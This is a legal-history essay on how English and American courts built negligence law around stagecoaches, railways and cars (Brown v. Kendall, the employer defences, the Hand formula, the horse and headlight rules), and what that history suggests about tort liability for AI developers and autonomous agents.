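# How common-law courts absorbed the railway and the automobile, and what that predicts for AI liability

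## How judges make liability law, and what they had before the railway

Liability law settles who pays when one person's activity injures another. In England and the United States, most of it is common law, made by judges deciding cases rather than by legislatures. Accidents fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Judges worked out most of modern accident law in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while deciding cases about trains, cars and factory-made goods. Courts now have to apply it to AI systems, whose behavior their makers cannot fully predict. The history bears on whether judges can adapt the law quickly enough and whether the rules they make early on will suit later systems.

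### From an injury to a rule

A common-law rule starts with somebody getting hurt. In *Brown v. Kendall*, an 1850 Massachusetts case reprinted in full in Witt and Tani's *Liability for Unintentional Harms*, two dogs were fighting in front of their owners. George Kendall beat the dogs with a stick about four feet long to separate them. As they moved toward him, he backed away, raised the stick over his shoulder, and hit George Brown, who was standing behind him, in the eye. Brown, the plaintiff, sued Kendall, the defendant.

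At a trial, the jury finds the facts and the judge tells it what the law is. Kendall's lawyers asked the judge to tell the jury that Brown could not recover if Kendall had used ordinary care, and that Brown had to prove that he had not. The judge refused and instead told the jury that if Kendall had no duty to part the dogs, he was liable unless he had taken extraordinary care, and that Kendall had to prove that he had. The jury found for Brown.

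If the case had ended at trial, Brown would have had his money and later judges would have had no ruling to follow. But Kendall's side challenged the jury instructions in the state's highest court, and Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that they were wrong. If Kendall was doing something lawful and hit Brown by accident, Brown could recover only by proving that Kendall had not taken due care. The court ordered a new trial, and from then on trial judges in Massachusetts had to instruct juries Shaw's way. His decision was a precedent, a decision that lower courts in the same system must follow in later cases and that courts elsewhere may find persuasive.

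The legal ground of a decision binds later courts, but dicta, which are remarks unnecessary to the decision, do not. Older English judges had said that a person hurt by another's direct act could sue in trespass, which sounded like liability without fault. Shaw answered that they had been discussing which kind of action to bring, and that their dicta were "no authority" on whether a blameless person must pay.

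A legislature can override any such rule by statute. Kendall died during the suit, and at common law his death would have ended Brown's claim. A Massachusetts statute had reversed that rule, so the suit continued against Kendall's executrix. Legislatures also make exceptions for single industries. Witt and Tani note that Congress has shielded vaccine makers from ordinary tort suits over reactions to childhood vaccines, and that several states have done something similar for private space flight.

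An English ruling with little weight at home could still become law abroad if it persuaded a court with the power to bind others. In 1839 the US Supreme Court had to decide how careful a stagecoach owner must be towards his passengers. According to *The Common-Law Background of Nineteenth-Century Tort Law* (Kaczorowski 1990), it took its answer from an English case of 1797, *Aston v. Heaven*, which held that the owner does not guarantee a passenger's safety but is liable for the slightest negligence. *Aston* survives in Isaac Espinasse's reports of rulings at trial, which English judges thought very little of. At these trials, known as nisi prius, a single judge sat with a jury to try the facts, and the full court at Westminster settled any point of law afterwards. *The Origin and Effect of the Nisi Prius Reports* says that Lord Ellenborough averaged at least eleven trials a day in 1812,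 in courtrooms that were often noisy and had no proper library. Another chief justice complained in 1824 that lawyers were citing opinions "hastily formed and delivered in the hurry of trial".

The same distinctions govern a lawsuit today, and the AI cases turn on them.

| Step | What happens | Does it make law? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff alleges facts and asks for a remedy. | No. Nobody has tested the facts or ruled on the law. |
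| Motion to dismiss | The defendant asks the judge to end the case before any evidence. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give a remedy. | No. A refusal means only that the claim may go on. |
| Verdict | The jury decides the facts and says who wins. | No. It settles the dispute between these parties. |
| Settlement | The parties agree on terms and drop the case. | No. It can also stop a higher court from ever ruling. |
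| Appellate decision | A higher court says whether the court below got the law right. | Yes, for the courts below it in the same system. |

A judge who refuses a motion to dismiss has not found that the defendant did anything wrong, and another judge may disagree with the ruling. If a party appeals, however, the higher court's answer is binding law, even though nobody has yet proved the facts. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and a federal court that hears a tort claim must apply the law of the state. If the state's highest court has not ruled on the question, the federal court must predict how it would rule, though state courts are free to ignore the prediction.

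Most suits end before the step that makes law. Oldham (2018) points out in *The Law of Negligence as Reported in The Times, 1785–1820* that the overwhelming majority of civil jury trials in England around 1800 ended with the verdict, and the law reports left out nearly all of them. Judges therefore make law from a small and probably unrepresentative sample of accidents. The sample depends on who can afford to appeal and who would rather pay to avoid a ruling.

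### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The plaintiff has to prove four things. Suppose a van driver reads a text message, misses a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The driver owed the cyclist a *duty* of care, as drivers do to others on the road. He *breached* that duty, because a reasonable driver watches the lights. The breach *caused* the injury, because he would have stopped if he had been watching. The broken leg is the *damage*; a near miss would give the cyclist no claim.

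The remaining element, *causation*, has two parts. The cyclist must show that she would not have been hurt but for the driver's carelessness. She must also show that the link between the carelessness and her injury was not too remote, a requirement known as legal or proximate cause. Courts have used this requirement to cut off liability for unforeseeable harm. White (2014), in *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930*, finds that they did so in three kinds of case: the kind or extent of the injury was unforeseeable, the way it came about was unforeseeable, or nobody would have thought the injured person was at risk.

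Suppose instead that the driver was alert and driving slowly, and the brakes failed without warning the day after a competent garage had passed them. Under negligence law, the cyclist gets nothing from the driver or the van's owner, because neither was careless. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. If it applied to van owners, this one would have to pay if the cyclist proved that the van caused her injury, and the garage's certificate would not matter.

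### Trespass, case and the stagecoach

An English lawyer in 1800 had to choose a form of action, a fixed type of claim with its own wording and requirements. For an accidental injury, he chose between trespass, which covered direct injuries, and "trespass on the case", or simply "case", which covered indirect ones. Lord Kenyon, the Chief Justice of King's Bench, explained the difference using the example of a log. If a man throws a log into the road and it hits me as it lands, I sue in trespass. If it is already lying there and I fall over it, I sue in case. The American states adopted this system along with the rest of English common law. Gifford (2018) explains in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that a plaintiff whose lawyer chose the wrong form lost for good.

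Road traffic was more complicated than the example of the log. Coaches averaged four or five miles an hour in 1750 and ten to fourteen by 1830. By the mid-1830s they carried about fifteen times as many passengers as forty years before, and collisions had multiplied. The *Catalogue of Dampier Manuscripts* (2018) of Lincoln's Inn, a London society of barristers, records a suit from Kenyon's time in which the defendant had negligently driven his cart into the plaintiff's carriage. The plaintiff sued in case and lost because a collision was a direct injury, for which he should have sued in trespass. Kenyon thought the distinction between the two actions "perfectly clear".

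Some accidents were hard to classify as direct or indirect injuries. In *Leame v. Bray* (1803) the defendant, driving on the wrong side of the road on a dark night, ran his carriage into the plaintiff's. The crash threw the plaintiff's driver to the ground, the horses bolted, and the plaintiff jumped to save his life and broke his collarbone. He sued in trespass, the action for direct injuries. Bray's lawyers argued that the collision had only set off a chain of events that ended with the jump, which would have made trespass the wrong action and defeated the claim. The court held that the original force had carried through to the injury and that trespass was the right action. In a 1773 case, one judge had called the line between the two actions "very nice", meaning very fine, and William Blackstone, the commentator on English law, had resorted to Newtonian physics to draw it.

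A coachman seldom had enough money to be worth suing. His employer often did, but the law made employers answer for their servants' carelessness only in case, and the rule about directness required a different form of action for a direct injury. The courts relaxed that rule in stages. By *Williams v. Holland* (1833), a plaintiff could sue in case even for a direct injury, provided that it came from carelessness and not from intent. Case required the plaintiff to allege negligence, so as road accidents moved into it, lawyers argued more about how carefully the driver had driven. Parliament abolished the old forms of action in 1875.

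Newspaper reports give some idea of what these trials were like. Oldham went through *The Times* from 1785 to 1820 and found about ninety suits centred on negligence, roughly three quarters of them over collisions. In one, the evidence showed the defendants were "half way between the extremes of sobriety and drunkenness". In another, Kenyon said from the bench that he had counted fifteen passengers on the outside of a coach going up St Martin's Lane.

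### Why so few injured people sued

Claims for personal injury were nevertheless uncommon before about 1850, especially in America. Gifford gives several reasons. Many accidents happened on farms and in households, where the person at fault was a relative or friend with no money. There were few large companies to sue. Liability insurance did not exist, and lawyers thought it contrary to public policy because it would spare careless people from paying for the harm they caused. Abraham Lincoln handled twenty-one negligence cases in twenty-five years of practising law in Illinois, and only eight concerned bodily injury.

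The count comes from Abraham and White's *Transformation of the Civil Trial and the Emergence of American Tort Law*, which explains it mainly by a rule of evidence. From about 1600 until the middle of the nineteenth century, no one with a financial interest in the result of a civil trial could testify, including the plaintiff and the defendant, because judges feared perjury. A man run down by a wagon on an empty road could not tell the jury what had happened or describe his pain. The rule hurt companies less, because many states let a company's employees testify for it. Connecticut lifted the bar for the parties in 1848, and Parliament did so in 1851. Most other American states followed by the 1870s, but Arkansas did not until 1894.

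We can sensibly infer, but not show, that the rule kept people out of court, and it is hard to say how many suits it prevented. Abraham and White looked for direct evidence but found none, because trial records of the period rarely include testimony. The few local counts conflict: suits for trespass rose in one Wisconsin county in the decade after repeal, while tort suits in St Louis showed no significant increase until after 1910. The Civil War and the growth of industry also make it hard to compare the years before and after repeal.

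Lawyers' fees were the other great obstacle. Today an American accident victim usually pays a contingent fee, which is a share of the winnings if the claim succeeds and nothing if it fails. English law treated that arrangement as champerty, pursuing someone else's lawsuit for part of the proceeds, which statutes had made a crime. The loser also had to pay the winner's costs. Karsten and Bateman (2016), in *Detecting Good Public Policy Rationales for the American Rule*, quote a government mines inspector who reported in 1853 that victims of pit disasters had "no one to plead their cause". In response, the government paid for one widow's suit the following year and for her appeal, which failed.

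American courts disagreed about contingent fees. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the highest courts of Massachusetts, Alabama, Indiana and Michigan had banned them, while those of New York, Pennsylvania and Tennessee, among others, had allowed them, according to *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, 2024). The permissive view prevailed by persuasion, much as *Aston v. Heaven* had gained acceptance in America. From 1824, courts in one state after another approved the fees, quoting each other's opinions and usually reasoning that a poor person had no other way into court. The US Supreme Court upheld a contingent fee contract in 1853, and in 1884 it upheld one that gave the lawyer half of the recovery. Maine did not allow contingent fees until 1965.

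Oldham's work suggests that many negligence suits never reached the law reports. Lord Ellenborough's trial notes alone contain 287 cases that Oldham could identify as negligence disputes. Plaintiffs won twenty-two of one group of twenty-six cases in *The Times*, but only three of the twenty-six appear in the standard printed reports. In England, at least, people who had been in a collision did go to court and often won, but their cases seldom left a precedent.

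### Strict or fault-based?

Historians disagree about whether the law of 1800 made people pay for harm they had caused without any fault. This is separate from their dispute over whether later judges adopted negligence to spare the railways. Gifford, like most of the historians he cites, thinks the law did make people pay. He relies on remarks such as one from 1466, in which a judge said he would make a man pay if the man raised a stick to defend himself and accidentally hurt someone behind him. Shaw heard a case with almost exactly those facts in 1850 and said the opposite.

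Kaczorowski thinks that fault was the basis of liability by the eighteenth century, before industry had much influence on the law. He cites a chief justice who said in 1374 that a farrier who has done all he can for a horse should not be liable if it fails to recover. But that case involved a farrier and his customer, not two strangers on a road, and Kaczorowski accepts that carriers were strictly liable for losing goods. The early law is hard to describe partly because lawyers did not yet think of accidents as one subject. Harvard first taught a course on torts in 1870, and the following year Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that torts was "not a proper subject for a law book". Kaczorowski doubts that anyone will ever settle whether liability required fault, because few tort cases before the nineteenth century depended on the answer.

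## Negligence: how reasonable care became the rule for trains and cars

*Brown v. Kendall* arose from an accident involving a stick and two dogs, but Chief Justice Shaw set a standard that could apply to any accident. He defined ordinary care as the care prudent people would take in the circumstances to guard against probable danger. A man firing a gun therefore had to take more care in a town than on an open marsh. The duty applied even if the parties had no contract or other earlier relationship. Gifford cites White's view that judges wanted a duty this broad because railways and other machines were injuring strangers, whereas older negligence cases had mostly involved a specific duty to a limited class of people. Shaw also required the plaintiff to show that he had been careful himself, which became very important once people were suing railways.

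### Passengers and goods

A carrier of goods had to pay for nearly any loss. In *Dale v. Hall*, an English case of 1750 that Kaczorowski discusses, water leaked through holes that rats had made in the bottom of a ship and rusted a cargo of metal goods. The shipmaster showed that he had taken all possible care, and the jury found for him. The court ordered a new trial because only an act of God or the King's enemies excused a carrier, however careful he had been. William Jones, who wrote the leading eighteenth-century treatise on the subject, thought carriers should be liable even for robbery, since they might otherwise collude with "desperate villains".

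Railway passengers had less protection than the owners of goods. In *Readhead v. Midland Railway* (1869), the metal tyre on a carriage wheel broke, and the carriage derailed, injuring Readhead, a passenger. An air bubble in the weld, which no inspection could have found, had caused the break. Readhead argued that by selling him a ticket the company had guaranteed a safe carriage. The court held that the company had promised only reasonable care, because it would be unjust to read into the contract a promise that no railway could keep. Readhead therefore recovered nothing, although the owner of a crate smashed in the same derailment could have claimed its value unless a contract said otherwise.

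The decision applied English judges' existing rule for stagecoach passengers to trains. It also settled that a person injured by a defect nobody could have discovered bears the loss.

### Who got hurt

Between 1872 and 1875, about 1,300 people died and more than 4,000 were injured on British railways each year. By the 1890s, according to Gifford, American railways were killing about 6,000 people a year and injuring another 40,000, including passengers, people in wagons at crossings, and children walking beside the tracks.

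Railway workers fared worst, making up more than half of the British casualties. In the United States, *Historical Study of Personal Injury Litigation* (Russell, 1991) reports that one in every 117 train workers died on the job in 1889 and one in twelve was injured. These workers, the firemen, conductors and brakemen who rode on the trains, were a fifth of the railway workforce but accounted for 56% of its deaths.

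Passengers nevertheless brought most of the English railway claims in the law reports. Workers seldom had a case worth bringing, because judges had given employers three defences that could defeat a claim even when someone at the company had clearly been careless.

### Three defences and how they ended

An employer is ordinarily liable for the carelessness of its employees, but the fellow-servant rule made an exception when the victim was another employee. The rule came from *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837), in which an English court refused to make a butcher pay after an overloaded van collapsed under his servant and broke the man's thigh. A South Carolina court applied the rule to a railway in 1841. Shaw adopted it the following year in *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad*, where an engine driver had lost a hand because a switchman left a switch in the wrong position. Shaw reasoned that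 a worker was as likely as his employer to know about careless colleagues and could guard against them just as well. That may have been true in a small workshop, but an engine driver could do little about a switchman several miles down the line.

Shaw also said that an employee takes on the ordinary perils of the job. Courts developed this idea into the doctrine of assumption of risk, under which a worker who knew of a danger and kept working was treated as having accepted it. Some courts applied the defence even where the employer had negligently created the danger. Many also held that an employer who followed the trade's usual practice could not be negligent.

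The third defence, contributory negligence, applied to everyone. *The Burdens of All* (Ranney 2021) describes the case of William Hartfield, a two-year-old who wandered onto a road near Utica, New York, in 1836 and was hit by a sleigh coming down a steep hill. The court blamed his parents for letting him out alone, attributed their carelessness to him, and held in 1839 that he could recover nothing, though it also doubted that the driver had been careless. In 1931 the Kansas Supreme Court applied the rule to a motorist killed at a railway crossing, denying any payment for the death even though overgrown vegetation had hidden the train and the crew had failed to sound the bell.

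| Defence | When it arose | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow-servant rule | England 1837; South Carolina 1841; Massachusetts 1842 | Several Midwestern states, for railway workers, in the 1860s and 1870s; Congress, for interstate railway workers, in 1908; Parliament in 1948 |
| Assumption of risk (by workers) | Grew out of the same cases | House of Lords sharply limited it in *Smith v. Baker* (1891); Congress abolished it for interstate railway workers in 1939 |
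| Contributory negligence as a complete bar | England 1809; New York 1839 | Congress, for interstate railway workers, in 1908; Mississippi, for all accidents, in 1910; Parliament in 1945; all but four American states by 2018 |

Judges softened these rules long before anyone abolished them. In the 1850s Georgia and Illinois tried comparing the fault of the two sides. Other courts held that an employer had a duty of its own to provide a safe workplace, or that a worker who reported a hazard could keep working for a while without losing his claim. Florida's chief justice complained in 1886 that under contributory negligence "one alone must bear all the damage, provided that one is the plaintiff".

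He was still bound by it, and legislatures made most of the decisive changes. The federal act of 1908 reduced a railway worker's damages in proportion to his own fault. A brakeman who was 60% to blame for a $10,000 injury could now collect $4,000, where the common law gave him nothing. Over the following decade, workers' compensation statutes took most other workplace injuries out of tort law. In accident cases generally, a plaintiff's own fault continued to bar recovery for much longer. Ranney attributes the delay after 1910 mainly to fear of giving juries more power. Some courts eventually changed the rule themselves, as California's Supreme Court did in 1975.

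### Did judges do this to help the railways?

In 1977 the legal historian Morton Horwitz argued that American judges had used the negligence standard to subsidise industry. If a railway had to pay only for accidents caused by its carelessness, victims paid for the rest. To give railways the same help in cash, a legislature would have had to raise taxes and defend the decision to voters, whereas judges could do it through technical doctrine. Lawrence Friedman, another legal historian, thought judges shared the public's enthusiasm for railways and made law accordingly, without any conspiracy.

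Some judges did mention the railways' interests. In 1853 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld an award to a passenger whom railway staff had negligently thrown from a train. The court said it wanted "the most perfect safety", but also rules reasonable enough that investors would keep putting money into "these very useful, and now almost indispensable enterprises". Because the plaintiff won, the case doesn't clearly support either side.

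Gary Schwartz, a law professor, tested the subsidy thesis by reading every published appellate tort decision from nineteenth-century New Hampshire and California. He later did similar work on South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware. He found that judges worried about dangerous machines, often decided doubtful points in favour of victims, and had little patience with companies that argued that safety cost too much. Gifford objects that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, where much of the industry was.

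Russell's more basic objection is that Schwartz's account of industrial accidents cannot show that the law was humane, because it excludes the people who suffered most of those accidents. Of the eighteen appellate decisions on personal injury in South Carolina before 1860, fourteen concerned injured slaves. Schwartz set those cases aside as special, and he treated the harsh law on railway workers as another exception.

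Appellate opinions are also easy to misread. *State v. Tupper*, the first published South Carolina appeal involving a railway, was a prosecution. The company had run steam engines past a street in Charleston where its charter allowed none, and the appeal was about what the charter meant. But Schwartz cited the case as evidence that judges held railways to a strict standard.

Russell prefers the records of trial courts, which contain strikingly few injury suits. Only 5 of 291 civil suits in Chippewa County, Wisconsin, between 1854 and 1864 were for torts of any kind. The St Louis court he cites heard 57 tort suits in forty-five years. In roughly its first seven years, the South Carolina railway faced three injury suits in the court most likely to hear them. One came from a passenger whose carriage overturned when an axle broke. He asked for $5,000, lost, and had to pay the company $29 in costs.

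These counts are good evidence that the courts provided very little compensation before 1860, whatever the appeal judges wrote. They reveal little about motive, since a docket does not record why a judge preferred one rule to another, and they omit the private payments that some railways made as charity. Appellate opinions contain the rule and the reasons the judges were willing to publish, but they do not show how many people gave up before reaching a lawyer.

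The trial records do create a problem for Horwitz, because if hardly anyone sued, switching from strict liability to negligence would have saved the railways little money at first. In Open Casebook's *Notes* on *Brown v. Kendall*, Witt and Tani prefer an account associated with the legal scholar Robert Rabin, in which the case marks the start of modern accident liability rather than a retreat from a more generous regime. Later figures fit this reading. In New York City, tort cases rose from 0.6% of one trial court's judgments in 1870 to 11.8% in 1910. Randolph Bergstrom, the historian who counted them, found that judges gave juries much the same instructions throughout. He concluded that people had become less willing to tolerate injuries that others caused.

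Gifford attributes the adoption of negligence to the technology itself. Locomotives hit people much harder than carts did, so injuries were worse and the potential liability was larger. Judges weighed that liability against the obvious value of railways and settled on negligence. Gifford regards the other proposed causes, such as liability insurance, specialist injury lawyers and even the liberal political ideas of the time, as largely products of industrialisation.

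The timing does not fit this theory well. Shaw decided *Farwell* in 1842 and *Brown* in 1850, but Gifford places the accident crisis in the 1870s, and the trial records show no surge in claims for Shaw to limit. Judges may have seen the crisis coming. Gifford's argument also depends on the earlier law having been strict. Kaczorowski denies this, arguing that judges had been adjusting tort rules to suit public policy for centuries and already had a fault standard. Judges knew that railways were valuable and sometimes said so, and the rules they chose left many victims unpaid, but nobody has shown that they chose those rules because of the railways' value.

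### The car inherits the rule

By the time the first motorists took to the road, courts had spent a century deciding whether coachmen had driven carefully, and they asked the same question about chauffeurs. In 1908 the English Court of Appeal heard the claim of a passenger who had hurt her foot getting out of a London motor omnibus after it skidded on a greasy road. The bus had been going at about five miles an hour, and she could not show that anyone had driven it badly. The court held that she had to prove negligence and rejected her claim.

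The number of accidents rose. Britain counted 4,886 road deaths in 1926, the first year of national statistics, and close to 8,000 a year at the peak in the mid-1960s. In the largest American counties, car accident cases made up 53% of tort trials in 2001. But the standard remained the one Shaw had described, under which negligence depends on the risk a driver takes, whatever the outcome. Suppose two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They have been equally negligent, though the second will owe far more in damages.

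### Putting a price on care

If care should rise with danger, how much is enough? Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, applies his formula to software. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. A defendant who omits the precaution is negligent if

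B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. P then has to stand for the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring.

Suppose a railway can fit a spark guard to an engine for $200 a year. Without the guard, there is a 1% chance each year of a fire that does $50,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $500. With it, the chance falls to 0.2% and the expected loss to $100. Spending $200 would prevent $400 of expected damage, so the railway is negligent if it does not fit the guard. If it fits the guard and a fire starts anyway, the farmer whose hay burns has no claim in negligence.

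Suppose an AI developer can spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that would halve the chance of an accident costing $1 billion.

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Chance with it | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $500,000 | $2 million | No |
| 1% | 0.5% | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |

Omitting the safeguard is reasonable in one row and negligent in the other. It becomes negligent when the yearly chance rises above 0.4%, the point at which the safeguard prevents exactly $2 million of expected loss.

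A railway ran many engines over the same routes, so it could count the fires they caused and judge whether it was taking reasonable care. An AI developer has no such record for an accident that has never happened, and it would learn little by waiting. The chance of getting through ten years without an accident is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 99% if it is 0.1%. By then, the developer would have replaced the system many times over.

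Juries normally consider how likely and how serious the harm looked, and what the defendant could have done about it, without doing this arithmetic. Some scholars object to the formula in principle. Gregory Keating argues that people should avert physical injury as far as they reasonably can, not only when doing so is efficient. But any version of reasonable care depends on some idea of the danger. Courts also judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, since almost any accident looks likely once it has happened. A plaintiff can sometimes overcome a developer's ignorance by arguing that the developer should have tested the system, because testing is a precaution too. That argument works only if a reasonable test would have found the problem.

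### What the defendant has to foresee

Foreseeability limits liability even when the defendant has been careless. In *Ryan v. New York Central* (1866), a railway negligently set fire to its own woodshed and the flames spread to a house about 130 feet away. The court held that the railway did not have to pay for the house because the damage was too remote a consequence of its negligence.

Kowert describes a Kentucky case in which a tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a street, where it exploded. The court held that the railway might be liable if a man had carelessly lit a cigar nearby, but not if he had set fire to the gasoline on purpose. Under that rule, a deliberate act was considered unforeseeable and broke the chain of responsibility. Most American courts have since abandoned the distinction and now ask whether the defendant should have expected something of the kind.

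Courts also tend to define broadly the kind of accident a defendant should have foreseen. In *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a badly protected construction site. The car knocked a worker into a vat of boiling liquid. New York's highest court said the defendant did not have to anticipate the "precise manner of the event" and left the matter to the jury. Kowert expects judges to treat AI developers the same way. A developer that should have expected people to misuse its software could not escape liability by saying it had not expected the software's response. The jury would then divide the fault between the developer and the person who misused the software.

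The strongest recent case for a special approach is *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026), which deals with autonomous agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. In one of its examples, an agent that schedules operations at a hospital wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and he dies. His family sues the developer, which replies that no one could have predicted the unusual interaction between the agent and the hospital's data that caused the mistake.

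The outcome of a negligence case may depend on whether a judge or a jury decides if the harm was foreseeable. American courts consider foreseeability at three points: when the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, when the jury decides whether the defendant was careless, and when the jury decides whether the injury was too remote. The judges in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) disagreed about where foreseeability belonged. A guard's mishap with a passenger's package of fireworks had caused an explosion that injured a woman some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed no duty to someone it could not have foreseen injuring. William Andrews, dissenting, said that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that foreseeability matters later, in deciding how far liability should extend.

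Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, but most states have kept it there, and some, including New York, examine it in detail on the facts of each case. In those states, Abungu argues, a judge might accept the developer's answer and end the hospital case before a jury heard it. Abungu would have such courts treat all personal injuries caused by an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable from the start. The family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was too remote a consequence.

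Abungu justifies this by denying that AI systems are unpredictable by nature. Developers choose complex neural networks over simpler models that people can inspect, and let agents act without specifying each step, because the results are better. They should therefore not be able to cite the resulting opacity as an excuse. On this view, a developer differs from the railway in *Readhead*, which did not choose to use a wheel with a bubble in it.

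This argument is persuasive up to a point. One objection is that opacity comes from the systems' complexity, not from their designers' decisions. Abungu replies that developers could have made different choices and knew the risks of the ones they made. But the suggested alternatives include decision trees and rule-based programs, which Abungu accepts are usually less accurate and harder to scale. For many tasks, the real alternative to an opaque agent is no agent. In Hand's terms, B would then be the whole value of the product, and a jury might reasonably decide that the developer was right to build it.

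Developers could also point out that the whole industry uses these methods. That argument often worked for employers in the late nineteenth century, but courts have since held that an entire trade can fall below a reasonable standard.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have a different objection to taking foreseeability out of duty. They argue that people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee, so liability for those harms will not make anyone safer. Abungu answers that the jury would still consider foreseeability later, and that a broad duty might push developers towards designs that are easier to understand. The first answer is better. It also shows how limited the reform is, since the proposed category covers almost any way an agent could injure someone. In practice, the reform would bring New York close to the position Arizona and Wisconsin have already reached.

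For the same reason, the fear that the proposal would stifle innovation seems exaggerated. It covers only personal injury, and although it gets the plaintiff to a jury, it doesn't establish that the developer did anything wrong. The family in the hospital case would still have to show that some affordable precaution was worth taking, and the developer holds most of the evidence for that.

American courts have occasionally helped plaintiffs in that position. In 1970 California's Supreme Court decided a case about a father and son who had drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard. Because the hotel's negligence had left the family without a witness, the court made the hotel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved the two. Abungu cites the decision in support of a broader duty. The decision might help plaintiffs more if courts also applied its reasoning to whether a defendant was careless,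 and required a developer that had not tested its agent properly to prove that the risk was too small to justify a safeguard.

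## Fixed rules of conduct: when courts said exactly what a careful driver must do

Under an open standard such as reasonable care, the jury decides after the accident what the driver should have done. A fixed rule specifies the conduct in advance. If the law requires drivers to stop, look and listen before crossing a railway, a driver who crosses without stopping is negligent, even if a jury would have thought it pointless to stop there.

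American courts set fixed rules for road users in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By the mid-1930s they were making exceptions to the best-known ones or dropping them.

### Keeping the case from the jury

The future president Richard Nixon, in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation* (1936), explained why defendants wanted such rules. Nixon, then a third-year law student at Duke, argued that faster cars had made accidents hard to reconstruct. A crash on a concrete highway often came from a tiny mistake that anyone was unlikely to be able to describe accurately by the time of trial. The jury was then free to favour either side, and it usually favoured the plaintiff, especially if it suspected the defendant was insured. In a survey of courts in four cities, plaintiffs won about two thirds of the verdicts.

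Defence lawyers therefore wanted the judge to decide. A judge can direct a verdict, or order the result, when the evidence allows only one. That is seldom possible when the question is what a reasonable person would have done. But if the law required the plaintiff to stop and he plainly had not, the judge could end the case, because under contributory negligence that breach alone defeated the whole claim.

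A fixed rule usually began with a trial judge who had seen many similar accidents and concluded that a certain kind of conduct was nearly always careless. He would rule that it was negligent as a matter of law, and if an appeal court agreed, later courts had to follow the ruling. Legislatures contributed by making some kinds of driving a crime. In most states, Nixon found, a driver who broke such a statute was automatically negligent in a civil suit. Elsewhere the jury could weigh the offence along with the other evidence.

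### Frightened horses

The rules about frightened horses helped plaintiffs. In November 1902 a woman was riding in a carriage to the railway station at Waterloo, Indiana, behind the hearse that carried her son's body. A motorist overtook them and frightened the horses. On his way back he drove towards the carriage at more than fifteen miles an hour, and his engine was very loud. The horses began to shy when he was 200 feet away, but he kept going until he was almost upon them. The horses whirled round, a wheel broke, and the woman fell out.

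In *McIntyre v. Orner* (1906), the trial judge told the jury that the motorist had been negligent if the alleged facts were true. The motorist objected that only a jury could decide what counted as negligence. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the instruction because the facts could lead to only one conclusion. The court said everyone knew that cars were "as yet, usually strange objects to horses", so a driver who saw a team take fright had to slow down or stop. The year before, in *Murphy v. Wait*, New York judges had left much the same question to the jury.

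Legislatures soon wrote more exact rules. From 1903 Illinois required a motorist to come to a full stop whenever a horse appeared about to take fright. Maryland's *Motor Vehicles* regulations of the same decade required him to pass an unattended horse at six miles an hour. If he met a woman or child driving a horse without a man, he had to get out on request and lead the horse past his car. Some of this was already common law. Kansas judges remarked in *McDonald v. Yoder* that their state's horse statute largely repeated it.

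Arkansas adopted a rule like that of Illinois in 1911, and a lawsuit there exposed its main weakness. A motorist had kept moving slowly towards a rearing horse, which overturned its buggy. According to the injured man, the motorist said afterwards that he had thought it safer to drive slowly past than to stop. The motorist denied saying so, but the state's highest court held that it would have been no excuse. The statute required him to stop, and he could not substitute his own judgement. The court made an exception in *Fleming v. Oates* (1916), where the frightened team was travelling in the same direction as the car, and left the jury to decide whether the driver should have stopped.

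Courts never had to overturn the horse rules, because horses disappeared from the roads. *Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl 2019) describes the change from horses to cars as surprisingly rapid. *Mass. General Laws c.90 § 14* still requires a motorist to stop for a frightened horse or cow if the person in charge of it signals. New Hampshire's *Approaching Horses* (1981) covers the same danger with an open standard, requiring drivers to take "every reasonable precaution". The outdated Massachusetts rule does little harm, since few motorists ever have to obey it.

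### Driving within the headlights

Early motorists often ran into unlit wagons at night. One California county banned cars from its roads between dusk and dawn, and the state's highest court upheld the ban in 1905. In 1909, Wisconsin's judges chose a less drastic rule.

In *Lauson v. Town of Fond du Lac* (1909), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a driver is negligent if he cannot stop within the distance he can plainly see ahead. The driver in that case was traveling no faster than eight miles an hour on a dark, rainy night. His one working headlight showed him only the next ten or twelve feet of road, but he needed fifteen to twenty feet to stop. He drove into a hole that workmen had dug for a culvert and left unlit behind a single fence board. A passenger sued the town. The jury found that the driver had not been careless, but the court overturned that finding. It dismissed the passenger's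 claim because Wisconsin law attributed a private driver's carelessness to the people riding with him.

No one had cited a similar case to the judges. The passenger's side relied on older Wisconsin decisions that driving horses without lights on a dark night was not negligent. The court refused to extend those decisions to cars, and said that driving a car without lights on such a night suggested an intention "to commit suicide". It reasoned that a team of horses will usually follow the road even when the driver cannot see it, and will stop at a barrier, but a car will do neither.

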